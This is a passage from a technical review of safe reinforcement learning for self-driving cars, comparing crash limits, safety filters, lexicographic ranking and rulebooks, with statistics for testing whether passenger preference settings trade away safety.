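| Limit and filter | 4, 3, 1 | 0.02 | 12.33 s |
| Full system | 1, 2, 2 | 0.02 | 11.87 s |

The limit alone nearly halved the average cost in dense traffic and made merging half a second slower. Crashes fell from about nine to five in 1,200 drives, but the difference is roughly one standard error, so chance could explain it. Teng, Huang and colleagues also found that the average cost swung widely during training when the agent had a limit but no filter.

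The effect of the passenger's preference is unclear. Teng, Huang and colleagues credit the improvement in the last row to the preference-dependent limit. A year earlier, Li, Yuan and colleagues published almost identical figures for that improvement but credited a different change, a method that estimates value from several steps at once. Neither article splits its results by preference, so they don't show how much more often an aggressive passenger's car would crash.

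Adding the three hazards into one cost creates a smaller version of the averaging trap, because a policy can offset more collisions with fewer failed merges. A separate limit on each hazard prevents this. *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2026), for example, uses one multiplier for how fast the car rotates and another for how far it slides sideways.

### Limits compared with fixed weights

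Girgis and colleagues provide a better test of whether limits work. They fine-tuned a model that turns images and language into driving, using either fixed weights or limits, and tested it on a difficult part of the newer NAVSIM benchmark. The limits required at least 99% of scenes to be free of at-fault collisions, and likewise for leaving the drivable area and for driving in the wrong direction. Progress, comfort and the other driving scores formed the reward. These are the results in real scenes:

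| Training | No at-fault collision | Stayed on drivable area | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 83.6% | 65.1 |
| Equal fixed weights | 90.8% | 66.1% | 95.4% | 49.0 |
| Fixed weights, mostly on drivable area | 93.2% | 76.5% | 89.0% | 62.3 |
| Limits, signals mixed before normalising | 95.5% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 74.3 |
| Limits, signals normalised separately | 95.7% | 92.8% | 79.6% | 77.4 |
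| Limits, proximal policy optimisation | 98.6% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 73.7 |

All rows except the first and last use GRPO, and both fixed-weight rows normalise the signals separately. Reinforcement learning with fixed weights made the model faster but less safe. With limits, the model became safer, though the two safest versions made less progress. A designer could in principle have found fixed weights that did as well, but neither set tested here did, which shows how easy such weights are to miss.

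Training in this framework aims to meet the limits but doesn't guarantee it, and no version met all of them. The best overall version left the drivable area in 7.2% of scenes, although the limit was 1%. It also had at-fault collisions in 14.7% of synthetic scenes that tested recovery from unusual positions.

The experiment also shows how GRPO can weaken a multiplier. Suppose the multiplier on cost is 0.9 and the weight on reward is 0.1, but reward varies by 1 among the trial drives and cost by only 0.1. If the learner mixes the two before normalising, reward still has more influence (about 0.1 × 1 = 0.10) than cost (about 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). Girgis and colleagues observed this in training. The multiplier for staying on the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, but progress kept improving and the policy still did not meet the limit.

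With separate normalisation, the model responded within about 1,000 training steps by leaving the drivable area less often and making less progress. Around step 2,500, collisions became more frequent and the collision multiplier rose sharply. Separate normalisation may require a large safety weight, which a multiplier can also reach without the designer's help because it responds to the measured crash rate.

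### Filters that replace dangerous actions

A runtime filter checks each action just before the car carries it out and replaces it if it looks dangerous. In the merging system, the filter predicts the car's position half a second ahead. If accelerating or changing lanes would bring the car too close to another vehicle, it slows down instead. Teng, Huang and colleagues caution that slowing down can be dangerous when another car is close behind, and the filter doesn't check for that.

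Other filters make the smallest correction that seems safe. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* describes a safety layer that considers only actions whose predicted cost is within the limit and picks the one closest to the agent's choice. For example, if an acceleration of a m/s² has a predicted cost of 0.2 + 0.1a and the limit is 0.3, the layer changes a choice of +2 m/s² to +1 m/s².

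Filters make credit assignment harder because the outcome belongs to an action that the agent didn't choose. Suppose the agent decides to accelerate into a gap, the filter brakes, and nothing happens. The designer has several ways to record this:

| What the learner records | What it can learn | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating, with the outcome of braking | Accelerating here is safe | False, and the agent comes to depend on the filter |
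| Braking, with its outcome | Braking here is safe | No evidence about accelerating |
| Braking with its outcome, and accelerating with a penalty | Avoid choices that the filter blocks | An overcautious filter teaches timid driving |
| A choice among permitted actions only | Which permitted action is best | No evidence about blocked actions |

Both merging studies record the replacement action with its reward and cost. That record is accurate, but the agent's estimate for a replaced action, such as accelerating, depends on what its network generalises from other situations. The agent may never learn that its own choice was unsafe. Li, Yuan and colleagues prove that replacing an unsafe action lowers the expected cost, but they assume that the filter also corrects later unsafe actions, so the proof doesn't show that the agent would choose safely without the filter.

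Adding the filter cut the average cost in dense traffic from 0.23 to 0.02. Crashes across the three densities rose from about five to eight, which could again be chance. The filter removed situations rated risky by the cost function, but the tests don't show that it prevented crashes. Since both studies recorded actions in the same way, they also can't show which of the four methods trains the agent best.

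Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Residual Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Safety-Critical Scenarios Decision-Making*, divide the credit between two networks. A main network proposes an action, a smaller safety network proposes a correction, and the car carries out a blend:

action = main + α(safety − main)

Here α is the safety network's share of the final action, which is large when the measured risk is high. With α = 0.8, the main network's proposal to accelerate at 2 m/s² and the safety network's correction to brake at 4 m/s² combine to give braking at 2.8 m/s². Each network learns from its own reward, and the main network's update shrinks to 1 − α of its normal size, which is 20% in this example.

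This reduces the credit that the main network gets for outcomes it mostly didn't cause. However, the main network also learns least from the most dangerous moments, so the car still needs the safety network. Wang, Chen and colleagues report up to 92.17% fewer collisions than with conventional algorithms. They also trained more often on risky moments, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the credit.

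A filter can also undermine the multiplier. Suppose a certain reckless choice always causes a crash unless the filter blocks it, and the filter blocks 95% of such choices. With a limit of 0.010 crashes per trip, the agent may make that choice on 20% of trips, because 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.010. Without the filter, it could do so on only 1%. The measured crash rate is the same in both cases, but if a sensor fault disables the filter, the agent that relied on it crashes on one trip in five. A separate limit on how often the filter intervenes would prevent the agent from relying on it to meet the crash limit.

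### Who should set the limit

The limit determines how much danger other people must accept, so a body that answers to them, such as a regulator, should set it, not the passenger. The passenger's preference belongs in the reward, so a hurried passenger gets the fastest driving possible within the permitted risk.

There is a serious case for letting the limit vary. People differ in how much risk they find comfortable, and Teng, Huang and colleagues argue that a car that ignores this loses its users' trust. Some trips, such as taking an injured person to hospital, are also worth more risk than others. If a strict limit makes the car too slow for impatient owners, they may switch the system off and drive themselves, perhaps more dangerously than the car would have at a looser limit.

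The first of these arguments mostly supports letting passengers choose a stricter limit than the public one, which harms nobody. The hospital trip needs a conditional exception, like the one ambulances have, rather than a style setting that any passenger could select on any day. The argument about impatient owners is the strongest. If looser limits kept these owners from taking over and driving more dangerously than the car, a regulator would have a reason to raise the limit, but it should do so for everyone and on evidence about total crashes.

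The merging experiments suggest that a looser limit may gain little. Li, Yuan and colleagues tried limits of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The average reward hardly changed, but the higher limits made training unstable and raised the average cost. But they rewarded keeping up with traffic, and a passenger who wants to go faster might gain more from the extra risk.

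## Ranking safety above preference when actions are chosen

A limit on crashes applies to whole trips, so preference can still outweigh safety at any single moment. Lexicographic choice instead applies to each decision. It ranks objectives the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first. The agent keeps only the actions that are best for safety, then picks the one the passenger likes most. This requires a separate value estimate for each objective.

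Suppose the hurried passenger's car has these estimates behind the slow vehicle:

| Action | Safety | Preference | Sum, equal weights | Sum, preference weight doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the gap | −0.10 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Close the gap | −0.12 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 1.08 |
| Overtake | −0.60 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 1.20 |

An agent that adds the safety and preference values closes the gap at equal weights and overtakes once the preference weight passes 1.6. An agent that ranks safety first considers only actions whose safety value is within a set tolerance of the best. At a tolerance of 0.05, it can keep the gap or close it, and it closes it because that action has the higher preference value. Doubling the preference weight doesn't change the choice, because overtaking falls outside the tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.01, the agent can only keep the gap.

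A designer can interpret the tolerance as a crash risk. If a crash subtracts 100 points, the safety value covers only crashes, and we ignore discounting, then closing the gap adds 2 crashes per 10,000 such decisions and overtaking adds 50. A tolerance of 0.05 allows up to 5 added crashes per 10,000, so closing the gap is within the tolerance and overtaking is not.

No fixed weight reproduces this rule in every scene. In a second scene, closing the gap lowers safety by 0.06 and raises preference by 5 points. The ranking keeps the gap because the safety loss exceeds its tolerance of 0.05. A weighted sum closes the gap in the first scene only if the preference weight is above 0.05, and any such weight also closes it in the second. In a related result, *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) proves that when the order of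 the ranking changes with the situation, some of the resulting policies match no weighted sum.

Because the rule measures every action against the safest one available, adding an action can change the car's choice even if the car doesn't take the new action. For example, adding a fourth action, dropping further back, with a safety value of −0.06 and a preference value of 0.1 raises the threshold to −0.11. Closing the gap no longer meets the threshold, so the car keeps its gap. A designer should therefore finalize the list of actions before tuning the tolerance.

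### Exact ties hardly ever occur

Without a tolerance, preference counts only when two actions tie exactly on safety, and learned estimates almost never tie. Two equally safe actions might be estimated at −0.1003 and −0.1001, and the choice between them then depends on the network's error. The passenger can move the slider from one end to the other without changing how the car drives.

A strict ranking can also keep the car parked, because driving always carries more crash risk than staying still. An agent that puts safety strictly first and estimates it well has no incentive to drive. Abouelazm and colleagues ranked progress high in their 2025 summed reward to avoid this.

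Ranking safety strictly above preference violates the continuity axiom of utility theory. The axiom holds that if a fast safe trip is better than a slow safe trip, and both are better than a crash, then some small enough chance of a crash makes the fast trip exactly as good as the slow one. A strict ranking rejects every such chance, however small, so its indifference point is an infinite distance per crash and no finite penalty can express it. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards: An Axiomatic Framework for Lexicographic MDPs*, build on earlier work that drops this axiom, and they identify a condition under which a single reward number can't represent someone's preferences and a ranked pair is necessary.

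Few people hold such preferences about driving, since nearly everyone accepts some risk to get anywhere. Wray and colleagues call a strict order too rigid for this reason. The usual solution is to treat small differences in safety as ties, using either a fixed threshold or a tolerance, also called slack. A threshold counts every action above a set safety value as equally safe. A tolerance does so for every action close enough to the safest one, as in the example.

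*Navigation In Urban Environments Amongst Pedestrians Using Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a third form, in which the tolerance is a factor. One network estimates safety and another estimates speed, and the speed network chooses among actions whose safety value is at least a set multiple of the best available safety value. When safety values are penalties, this form may let the car give up the most safety in the most dangerous situations. With a factor of 1.5, a best value of −0.10 allows actions down to −0.15, but a best value of −0.60 allows actions down to −0.90.

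### Thresholded Q-learning in city traffic

Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning builds the ranking into the learner. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to a 1998 paper by Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári. The agent starts with the set A₀ of all actions and narrows it one objective at a time:

Aᵢ(s) = the actions in Aᵢ₋₁(s) with Qᵢ(s, a) ≥ best Qᵢ in Aᵢ₋₁(s) − τ

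Here τ is the tolerance. The same sets also apply during learning. When the learner updates its estimate for objective i, it chooses the best next action only from those that the higher-priority objectives allow, so the preference estimate excludes any preference reward that the car could get only by driving dangerously.

The 1998 version used fixed thresholds and capped every value at its threshold. Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found this unsuitable for neural networks. If a collision scores −1, the threshold is −0.2 and γ is 0.99, then by their formula a network error of more than about 0.002 biases the estimates. They switched to a tolerance relative to the best action, as in the formula above.

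Their car drove in SUMO, a traffic simulator, through a crossing of a major and a minor road. It had nine actions: three strengths of braking, three of acceleration, holding speed, and a lane change to either side. Four objectives applied in this order:

1. Hand-written rules removed impossible lane changes.
2. A learned safety estimate penalised collisions, and also any time-to-collision below three seconds that was still falling.
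3. A learned estimate covered giving way and turning from the correct lane.
4. Hand-written rules preferred accelerating up to the speed limit, without extreme manoeuvres.

A passenger's style would fit in the fourth place, and the designer could change it there without touching the reward for safety. Li and Czarnecki compared two ranked agents with an agent trained on a weighted sum, over 1,000 random drives each:

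| Agent | Collisions | Failures to yield | Turning violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 32.9% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
| Ranked | 10.9% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Ranked, with a safety estimate for each nearby vehicle | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

None of the other weights tried for the sum did significantly better. At one stage of training the weighted-sum agent seemed to improve, but it had only learned to stop abruptly in the middle of the road and wait until the traffic cleared.

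The first two rows don't isolate the effect of ranking. The ranked agents had separate networks for safety and traffic rules, and hand-written rules handled part of the task, so the agents had less to learn. The last two rows better show the limits of ranking. Both agents used the same order of objectives, but the second estimated the danger from up to 32 vehicles separately and used the worst value for each action. Its collisions fell by two thirds because it estimated danger better. It also reached a good policy in about 500,000 training steps, compared with 3 million for the other ranked agent, and it crashed about as rarely on a ring road it was not trained on.

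### A correct order with wrong estimates

Ranking safety first rules out any action that fails on estimated safety, however strongly the user prefers it, but it doesn't make the estimate accurate. Suppose the learner has seen few failed overtakes and estimates the safety value of overtaking at −0.13 instead of the correct −0.60. With a tolerance of 0.05, overtaking passes the safety test, and the learner chooses it because the user prefers it.

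The tailgating example has the same problem. After 500 trips without a crash, the agent's safety estimate may be the same for a short gap as for a long one. The two gaps then tie on safety, so the agent chooses between them by preference and tailgates. Ranking prevents one kind of specification failure, in which preference outweighs a known danger, but it does not correct an attribution failure.

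A ranking can be more sensitive than a sum to errors in estimated safety. If keeping and closing the gap differ by 0.02 in safety and the tolerance is 0.03, an error of just over 0.01 that widens the estimated difference reverses the decision, however strong or weak the passenger's preference. Noise near the tolerance can make the car switch back and forth between actions.

### Small concessions add up

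The tolerance applies again at every decision, and a driving agent may make ten decisions a second. The top-ranked safety estimate for an action assumes that the car will drive as safely as possible afterward. It therefore treats each concession on safety as the final one, even though the car can make another a tenth of a second later.

If cₜ is the safety given up at step t, compared with the safest action there, the expected loss over the drive is

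c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …

If no decision gives up more than η in safety value, the discounted sum of these losses is at most η/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.05 per decision allows a total loss of up to 5 points. If the penalty for a crash is 100 points, a 5-point loss is equivalent to crashing immediately on one drive in 20.

A more ordinary case is a car that edges closer to the vehicle ahead for five seconds, losing 0.02 points at each of fifty steps. Its total loss after discounting is 0.79 points. The ranking would have rejected overtaking, which would have lost only 0.50 points, but it allows each of these smaller losses.

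Wray and colleagues turned the bound round to find a safe tolerance. To keep the total loss below δ, a designer sets the tolerance for each decision to

η = (1 − γ)δ

A total tolerance of 0.05 with γ = 0.99 allows a loss of 0.0005 per decision. Closing the gap in the three-action example loses 40 times as much, so the car keeps its gap and the passenger's preference again has almost no effect. With γ = 0.999, the tolerance per decision shrinks to 0.00005, far below the error of any realistic network.

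The bound describes the worst case, in which the car gives up the full tolerance at every step, and Wray and colleagues say that designers can relax it in practice. Tercan and Prabhu write that tolerances chosen to meet the bound are generally too tight to leave room for what users want. They cite earlier work that ignored the bound and still got useful results, though without the guarantee.

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) face the same difficulty in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that a family of ranked learners converges to the best strictly ranked policy if, among other conditions, the tolerance is smaller than the gap between any two action values. In the example, the tolerance must be below 0.02, which again means keeping the gap. A designer usually can't know these gaps in advance. For larger tolerances, they prove only that the loss in each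 of the top two objectives stays within τ/(1 − γ), the same bound as before. Li and Czarnecki also derived this bound, but they trained with a tolerance of 0.2 where a collision scored −1. At any discount factor above 0.8, the bound is larger than the collision penalty, so it guarantees very little.

The tolerance per decision can be larger if the car makes fewer decisions. If it chooses a manoeuvre every two seconds instead of an acceleration every tenth of a second, the same discounting over time gives γ = 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82 per decision, and the tolerance that keeps the total below 0.05 rises from 0.0005 to 0.009. But each manoeuvre also has a larger effect, so the safety conceded in choosing it will tend to be greater.

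Another remedy is to apply the tolerance to the whole policy. In a second family of methods from Skalse and colleagues, training first improves safety as far as it can, then improves preference while keeping expected safety within the tolerance of the level reached. This resembles a constraint, except that the attainable level of safety need not be known in advance. The methods don't guarantee safe driving during training.

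In *LexiSafe*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a similar sequence to learn from recorded data. They train one network first to reduce safety costs and then to increase reward. Training for reward can undo what the network learned about safety, so the second phase keeps a penalty on cost with an adjustable multiplier. They report fewer safety violations than constrained methods on a benchmark that includes driving. But the finished policy chooses actions directly, without a safety check at each step, so training on safety first doesn't guarantee that the policy will put safety above reward when it chooses an action.

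Fixed thresholds have their own problem with accumulated losses. Tercan and Prabhu describe earlier work showing that thresholded Q-learning fails when the top objective gives rewards during an episode rather than only at its end, because the learner ignores what it has already received. A car with a threshold of −0.15 might lose 0.10 points through near misses in the first minute and still treat a further loss of 0.15 as acceptable. Including the accumulated safety loss in the state would let the car apply the threshold to the whole trip, but it would make the learning problem harder.

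Tercan and Prabhu found another failure in a small maze, where the agent had to reach a goal first and avoid bad tiles second. Discounting lowered the value of every action except the last one before the goal, so only that action met the threshold and the agent ignored the bad tiles. Without discounting, every action met the threshold and the agent had no reason to go to the goal. They replaced Q-learning with a method that adjusts the policy directly and changes the direction of each update to avoid harming a higher-priority objective. This improved results but was still unreliable, reaching 90% success in 4 of 10 training runs on this kind of maze and 7 of 10 on another.

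### Rulebooks and orders with gaps

All these methods need a complete order of objectives. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues let designers leave parts of the order open. They developed the idea at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, for a planner that compares possible trajectories.

Each rule in a rulebook assigns a number to an outcome, zero for full compliance and more for a worse violation. Some rules rank above others, but not every pair is ranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. When one rule in every pair ranks above the other, this is lexicographic order.

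Their main example has a car approaching an obstacle in its lane, with four possible paths:

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane line | Passes too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes |
| b | No | No | Yes |
| c | No | Yes | No |
| d, longer than c | No | Yes | No |

Getting past the obstacle ranks highest and a short path ranks lowest. Lane keeping and clearance rank between them, but neither has priority over the other. Under this ranking, path a is the worst and c beats d, but b and c are incomparable. Ranking lane keeping above clearance selects b, and ranking clearance above lane keeping selects c. Censi and colleagues consider it useful to leave some priorities unordered, because a regulator can fix the ones that matter and leave the others to the manufacturer.

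Rulebooks also offer a way around the problem of ties. A clearance rule can score max(0, required clearance − actual clearance), which is exactly zero for every path that leaves enough room. Many paths then tie on clearance, so lower-ranked rules can decide between them without any tolerance. The planner computes these scores from predicted paths, so they don't have the same noise as learned values, though the predictions can be wrong.

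A passenger's preference fits at the bottom of the rulebook, because Censi and colleagues prove that adding a rule below all the others never reverses a comparison that the existing rules already determine. They also allow designers to merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, which limits trade-offs to objectives of equal priority.

The rules can still be ranked in the wrong order. In one planning experiment, two vehicles suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 m/s, one in each lane, and both moved slowly towards it. The car needed about 13 metres to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the planner steered the car into the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to brake and lowered the impact speed. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and crashed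 at a higher speed. Under a strict ranking, a lower impact speed affects the choice only if the options tie on every higher rule.

Censi and colleagues argue that the public, rather than engineers, should set such priorities through regulation. Their production code had about 15 rules, and they estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in a dozen ranked groups.

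*ScenicRules* (2026) instead adjusts the order to fit human judgements. Its algorithm starts with a hand-written rulebook, tries swapping every pair of rule groups, keeps the swap that best matches people's choices, and repeats until no swap improves the match. The adjusted rulebooks matched people's choices significantly better than the original did. But people who compare drives rarely see the crash that a risky habit would eventually cause, so a designer should exclude collision rules from the swaps.

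### Five ranked objectives at a junction

In 2026 Abouelazm and colleagues brought rulebook ordering into a learned driving agent. The agent crosses junctions without traffic lights in CARLA, using a camera, a laser scanner and navigation commands. It chooses a target speed and a sideways position, and a conventional planner turns these into a path. Its objectives, from highest to lowest, are:

1. Safety: no collisions and no leaving the road.
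2. Risk: enough clearance from others.
3. Lane keeping.
4. Progress at a suitable speed.
5. Comfort.

For each objective and action, the network estimates the whole distribution of possible returns. An average can't distinguish an action that always loses 1 point from one that loses 100 points 1% of the time and nothing otherwise. The agent compares the distributions of each pair of actions on safety first. If one action is better by more than the tolerance, it beats the other. Otherwise, the agent compares the pair on risk, then lane keeping, then the remaining objectives in order, until one action wins or no objectives remain. It then picks at random among the actions that no other action beats.

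The ranking also affects training. As in thresholded Q-learning, the network learns each action's comfort value under the assumption that the next action will come from the set the ranking allows.

Abouelazm and colleagues compared this agent with three others. Two learned from a summed reward whose weights shrank from level to level, as in their 2025 work, and one of these had several output heads to match the size of the ranked network. The third learned a separate estimate for each objective and averaged the estimates. The researchers trained each agent with three different random seeds and tested it at three unfamiliar junctions.

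| Agent | Collisions, lightest traffic | Collisions, medium | Collisions, densest | Reached the goal, densest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | 24.8% | 47.2% | 53.8% | 43.4% |
| Summed reward, several heads | 27.2% | 45.1% | 48.5% | 49.8% |
| Separate estimates, averaged | 40.3% | 61.7% | 60.4% | 39.1% |
| Ranked, tolerance 0.4 | 21.7% | 40.3% | 51.2% | 45.5% |
| Ranked, tolerance 0.2 | 17.5% | 31.4% | 35.3% | 63.7% |
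| As above, but order not used in training | 13.6% | 27.7% | 33.5% | 61.2% |
| As above, order used in training, risk and lane keeping unranked | 16.1% | 33.7% | 34.3% | 64.2% |

Averaging did worst, probably because it gives comfort as much influence as safety. Separate estimates therefore don't protect safety if the agent lets them offset one another.

Abouelazm and colleagues consider the ranked agent with a tolerance of 0.2 their best version, and it reached the goal more often than the summed-reward agents in all three kinds of traffic. Ranking progress fourth didn't make the car freeze, since almost every drive ended at the goal, in a collision or off the road. The results depended heavily on the tolerance. At 0.4, the ranked agent crashed slightly more often in dense traffic than the summed-reward agent with several heads.

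Two variants had fewer collisions than this version in the lightest and densest traffic. The one that ignored the order during training had the fewest at all three traffic levels, but in 3% to 5% of its drives the car did not crash, leave the road or arrive, so some of its advantage may come from waiting until time ran out. Leaving risk and lane keeping unranked made little difference as long as training used the order. When training ignored the order, the collision rate of the version that left them unranked rose to 45.3% in dense traffic.

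Three seeds are few for differences of this size. The summed-reward agent's collision rate in dense traffic had a standard deviation of 16.3 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for the ranked agent. If each seed counts as one independent result, the gap of 18.5 points is just under two standard errors. The ranked agent's steadier results are also an advantage, since a designer who can train only once is less likely to get a bad agent. Because the versions were compared on the test junctions, the best version's results may also be partly due to luck.

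An older result makes the gain look smaller. In 2025, Abouelazm and colleagues trained a risk-aware agent on a summed reward. In the lightest and densest traffic, its collision rates were only two to four percentage points higher than the ranked agent's. But it left the road far more often than the ranked agent, which did so in about 1% of drives. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different agents, but it suggests that an agent trained on a summed reward can come closer to the ranked agent's collision rate than the 2026 baselines did.

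Ranking also failed when the agent compared actions by a single summary of each distribution. With the average of the worst outcomes as the measure and a tolerance of 0.4, the agent collided in 73.8% of drives in dense traffic, more than any other agent in the table. Putting safety first therefore doesn't help if the agent compares the safety of actions badly. The test doesn't show that this measure is always worse, because the same tolerance may be looser under one measure than another.

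Even the preferred version, which ranked safety first in every decision, collided in 17.5% of drives in the lightest traffic. Its successes also come from a setting where crashes are common enough to fill a large part of each distribution. If a short gap caused one crash in 10,000 drives, the distributions for a short and a long gap would differ only in their lowest ten-thousandth, and the network would have almost no data there to learn from.

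## Testing whether the trained policy trades safety for preference

A car can still drive too close when a passenger asks for speed, even if its reward passed every check on paper and its ranking puts safety first. Only tests of the trained policy can reveal this. The six tests below catch different faults, and their results help the designer decide whether to change the reward or the training.

### Report crashes apart from any combined score

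Suppose one policy completes 80% of every CARLA route and never crashes, so its Driving Score is 80. Another completes every route but hits one car on 40% of them. The older rule multiplies a route's score by 0.6 for each vehicle hit, so the second policy scores 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 60 = 84. A designer who compares only the scores will choose the second policy, even though it crashes on 40% of routes.

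CARLA's current rule barely changes this result. With its factor of 1/1.7 for one vehicle hit, the second policy scores 83.5 and would stay ahead until it hit a car on 49% of its routes.

The rule can also rank a slow, careful drive below a dangerous one. For each quarter of the route that the car drives well below the speed of nearby traffic, the rule adds a penalty of up to 0.4 to the sum of infractions. A car that gets the maximum penalty in all four quarters and breaks no other rule scores 100/2.6, or 38, while one that keeps up with traffic but hits one pedestrian scores 50.

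CARLA's software also lists infractions per kilometre, so reporting them separately takes no extra work. Researchers should state which version of the scoring rule they used, because CARLA still supports older versions and advises against comparing scores from before and after the March 2025 change.

A harsher scoring formula doesn't solve the problem. The benchmark in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* gives a drive zero points if the car causes a collision or fails to reach its goal. In one test, a policy trained by self-play caused a collision in 21.2% of scenes and scored 39.7. A rule-based planner called PDM caused one in only 3.1% of scenes but scored 20.7, because it rarely reached its goal.

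### Sweep the preference setting through the same scenes

Next, the tester runs identical scenes at every preference setting, including both ends of each slider. If collisions increase as a slider moves toward one end, the passenger's preference is affecting safety. If collisions are equally common at every setting, something else is probably causing them.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* runs a sweep of this kind on one policy trained under many reward weights, changing one weight or threshold at a time. The sweep uses 1,000 busy scenes from Waymo's recordings, with a simple car-following model driving the other cars.

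| Change to the "normal" setting | At-fault collisions | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 8.95 m/s |
| Collision weight cut from 3 to 0.3 | 4.9% | 9.16 m/s |
| Time-to-collision threshold cut from 3 seconds to 0 | 4.8% | 9.69 m/s |
| Comfort weight cut to 0 | 3.9% | 9.79 m/s |
| Speed threshold cut from 20 to 10 m/s | 3.6% | 6.72 m/s |

Ignoring comfort increased speed the most and hardly changed the collision rate. Ignoring time-to-collision increased speed slightly less and added 11 collisions per 1,000 scenes. If these differences are real, a designer could make the car drive faster for a hurried passenger by relaxing the comfort term without changing the safety terms.

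These differences may be due to chance, since 11 or 12 collisions is only about 1.2 or 1.3 standard errors if we treat the runs as independent. Using the same scenes allows a more precise comparison, because the tester can count the scenes in which the outcome changed. If 14 safe scenes became crashes and 2 crashes became safe, the difference of 12 is three standard errors. If the counts were 36 and 24, the same difference is only about one and a half standard errors. The published totals don't show which case is closer to the truth.

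A "hurry" button usually changes several weights at once, so the tester should also run the exact combinations of weights passengers can select. In the same study, an "aggressive" profile with lower weights on comfort, collisions and leaving the road collided more often than the "normal" and "cautious" profiles.

The tester should report the worst setting as well as the mean, because an average like Surmann and colleagues' over 540 settings can hide a few dangerous ones. *Drive My Way*, by Wang and colleagues, reports results separately for each instruction, which is more useful.

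However, the highest crash rate measured across many settings is partly bad luck. If ten settings all have a true crash rate of 4% and the tester runs each on a different set of 1,000 scenes, the highest measured rate will be about 5% on average. Running the worst setting again on fresh scenes corrects for this.

Safety may also stay the same across preference settings because the settings do not change how the car drives. In one experiment, researchers cut the weight on lane alignment to about a fiftieth, and the car was out of line with its lane just as often as before. A tester should therefore check that the driving style changed before concluding that a preference is harmless.

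### Count the evidence behind each setting

A clean record may only mean that the test was too short. If the true rate is λ crashes per kilometre, the probability of driving n kilometres without one is about e^(−λn). This falls to 5% when λn = 3, so after n kilometres without a crash the tester can say with 95% confidence that

crash rate ≤ 3/n

After 100,000 km without a crash, the upper bound on the crash rate is one per 33,000 km. If the tester divides those kilometres equally among ten preference settings, each setting gets only 10,000 km, and its bound is ten times looser, at one crash per 3,300 km. The tighter bound applies only to the average crash rate over the ten settings.

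Using ten separate bounds also raises the chance that at least one is wrong. For 95% confidence that all ten hold at once, the 3 in the formula becomes 5.3, which loosens each setting's bound to one crash per 1,900 km. For a single setting's 95% bound, one crash raises the 3 to 4.7.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock used the exact form of this calculation to work out how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they match the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The cars would have to drive 275 million miles (443 million km) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Testing ten preference settings separately would take the same fleet 125 years.

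Ordinary crashes are easier to test for because they are more common. Human drivers have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Showing that one setting is no worse than human drivers takes about 1.6 million crash-free miles, or 26 days for the same fleet. Testing ten settings takes about nine months. These are minimums, since any crash lengthens the test.

Testers can identify a poor driving system much sooner. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the open-source system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a test track. The measured crash rate was about 3 per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. A system with that rate has only a 5% chance of driving 1,000 miles without a crash.

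A tester can learn more from the same distance by staging rare events, as described earlier for hard braking, or by using earlier evidence. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) describes conservative Bayesian inference, in which the tester states only the prior knowledge they can justify, considers every prior distribution that fits it, and reports the most pessimistic result. Results from calm settings could serve as prior knowledge about a hurried one only if the tester has grounds to think the car drives similarly in both, even though the hurried setting is meant to make it drive differently.

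### Remove one group of reward terms at a time

Retraining without a group of reward terms shows what that group contributes, as long as the tester measures safety separately. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*, trained a planner that scores 16,384 possible four-second paths and picks one. They sorted its rewards into safety, progress and comfort, and tested three combinations on about 12,000 recorded scenes. Higher is better in every column.

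| Rewards used in training | No at-fault collision | Time-to-collision | Progress | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 98.6 | 96.3 | 63.3 | 72.0 |
| Safety and progress | 98.4 | 97.8 | 83.8 | 82.4 |
| Safety, progress and comfort | 97.8 | 97.0 | 84.1 | 85.3 |

The combined score rose by 13.3 points while the collision score fell. If each lost point means that 1% of scenes had an at-fault collision, the share of such scenes rose by more than half, from 1.4% to 2.2%. That is about 100 more collisions in 12,000 scenes, too many to explain by the choice of scenes. The increase could still come from chance differences between training runs, because the table gives only one result per combination. The time-to-collision score improved slightly, so safety did not get worse on every measure.

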